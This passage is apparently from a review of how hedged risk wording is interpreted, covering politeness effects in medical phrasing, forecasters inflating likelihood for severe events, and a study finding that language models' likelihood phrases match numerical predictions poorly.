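Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases, the peaks were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. This similarity supports the politeness explanation, but people who already thought the doctor expected deafness may have decided afterwards that he was being tactful. The researchers also left out 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness, so the results apply only to those who agreed about which was worse.

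Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the wording. In *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information*, Clelland (2022) found that people didn't think a severe side effect was more likely when the text said that "a few" people suffered it, though they considered this wording tactful. A chatbot could therefore say that "a few people" experience a side effect, but Clelland also found that speakers use words such as "some" to play down a threat.

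People may also be wrong to assume that a speaker is being tactful. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, also part of Clelland's thesis, participants took the role of a health specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis. Letters to the patient were longer than letters to the patient's doctor and contained more words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but they didn't contain more explicit hedges such as "possibly" and "maybe". If real specialists write similarly, a patient who interprets "possibly" as tact will overestimate the danger.

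Severity can also affect the likelihood that speakers choose. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found that weather forecasters in Southeast Asia tended to put an event in a higher likelihood category when they thought its impact would be more severe. Changing the severity had no clear direct effect in Malaysia or the Philippines, but forecasters who perceived greater severity gave higher likelihoods in every country. If a forecaster raises the likelihood because an event is severe, and the listener raises it again for the same reason, the listener's estimate could be much higher than the evidence supports.

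Someone who raises the probability of an outcome because it is severe, and then weighs the size of the loss, counts severity twice. This often doesn't affect the decision. A shift from 59% to 67% matters only if the threshold for acting is between those figures, and the threshold for the cleaning mixture is far below both. Double counting matters more when caution has serious downsides. Bonnefon and Villejoubert warn that patients who overestimate the probability of a side effect may choose the wrong treatment.

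All of these studies concern human speakers. Users may not expect tact from a chatbot, in which case a severe outcome should raise their estimates less. They may lower their estimates if they read "This might be toxic" as a routine disclaimer. A few participants in the medical search experiment thought the system hedged to avoid liability.

### How models word risks

A chatbot's risk wording can also mislead if it doesn't match the evidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions, supposedly about floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants or hikes to see the northern lights. For each set, the models chose one of seven phrases to describe likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase to describe how certain the prediction was, from "completely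 uncertain" to "completely certain".

The models usually gave the same phrase when a prompt was repeated, but their phrases didn't reliably match the numbers. They were much worse at describing how certain a prediction was than how likely the event was. A model might also describe identical numbers differently depending on whether the subject was a drug reaction or a restaurant. When the researchers supplied summary statistics instead of leaving the models to calculate them, the subject mattered less, but the phrases still matched the numbers poorly.

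The study's calibration score mainly measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. It doesn't measure how people interpret those phrases, so a model could score well and still alarm or reassure its readers too much. Seven of the nine models were open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, though the group included GPT-5.4.

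The range of risks in the study is a more serious limitation for safety advice. The lowest likelihood was 5%, which is 300 times the threshold for avoiding the cleaning mixture. "Exceptionally unlikely" could describe a risk of 1%, at which the user should avoid the mixture, or 0.01%, at which they could use it. A number would help more than a phrase, if the model has good grounds for one. Yet Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

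Users also need to know whether "might cause harm" refers to a hazard or a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while the risk depends on how likely the harm is. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its highest category for evidence that something causes cancer. Many people were alarmed because, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues explain, the announcement didn't make clear that the category doesn't measure how much the meat raises the risk. "Processed meat might give you cancer" is misleading in the same way, because it could describe a small increase in risk or a large one.

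None of the user studies considered here isolates how hedging affects users' responses to a chatbot's advice about household chemicals or food. The medical search experiment isolated the effect of hedging, but it didn't compare hedged warnings with hedged reassurances. It is therefore unclear whether users respond more cautiously to "I'm not sure, but this dose seems safe" than to "This dose is safe", and whether "I'm not sure, but this dose seems dangerous" makes them too willing to ignore the warning.
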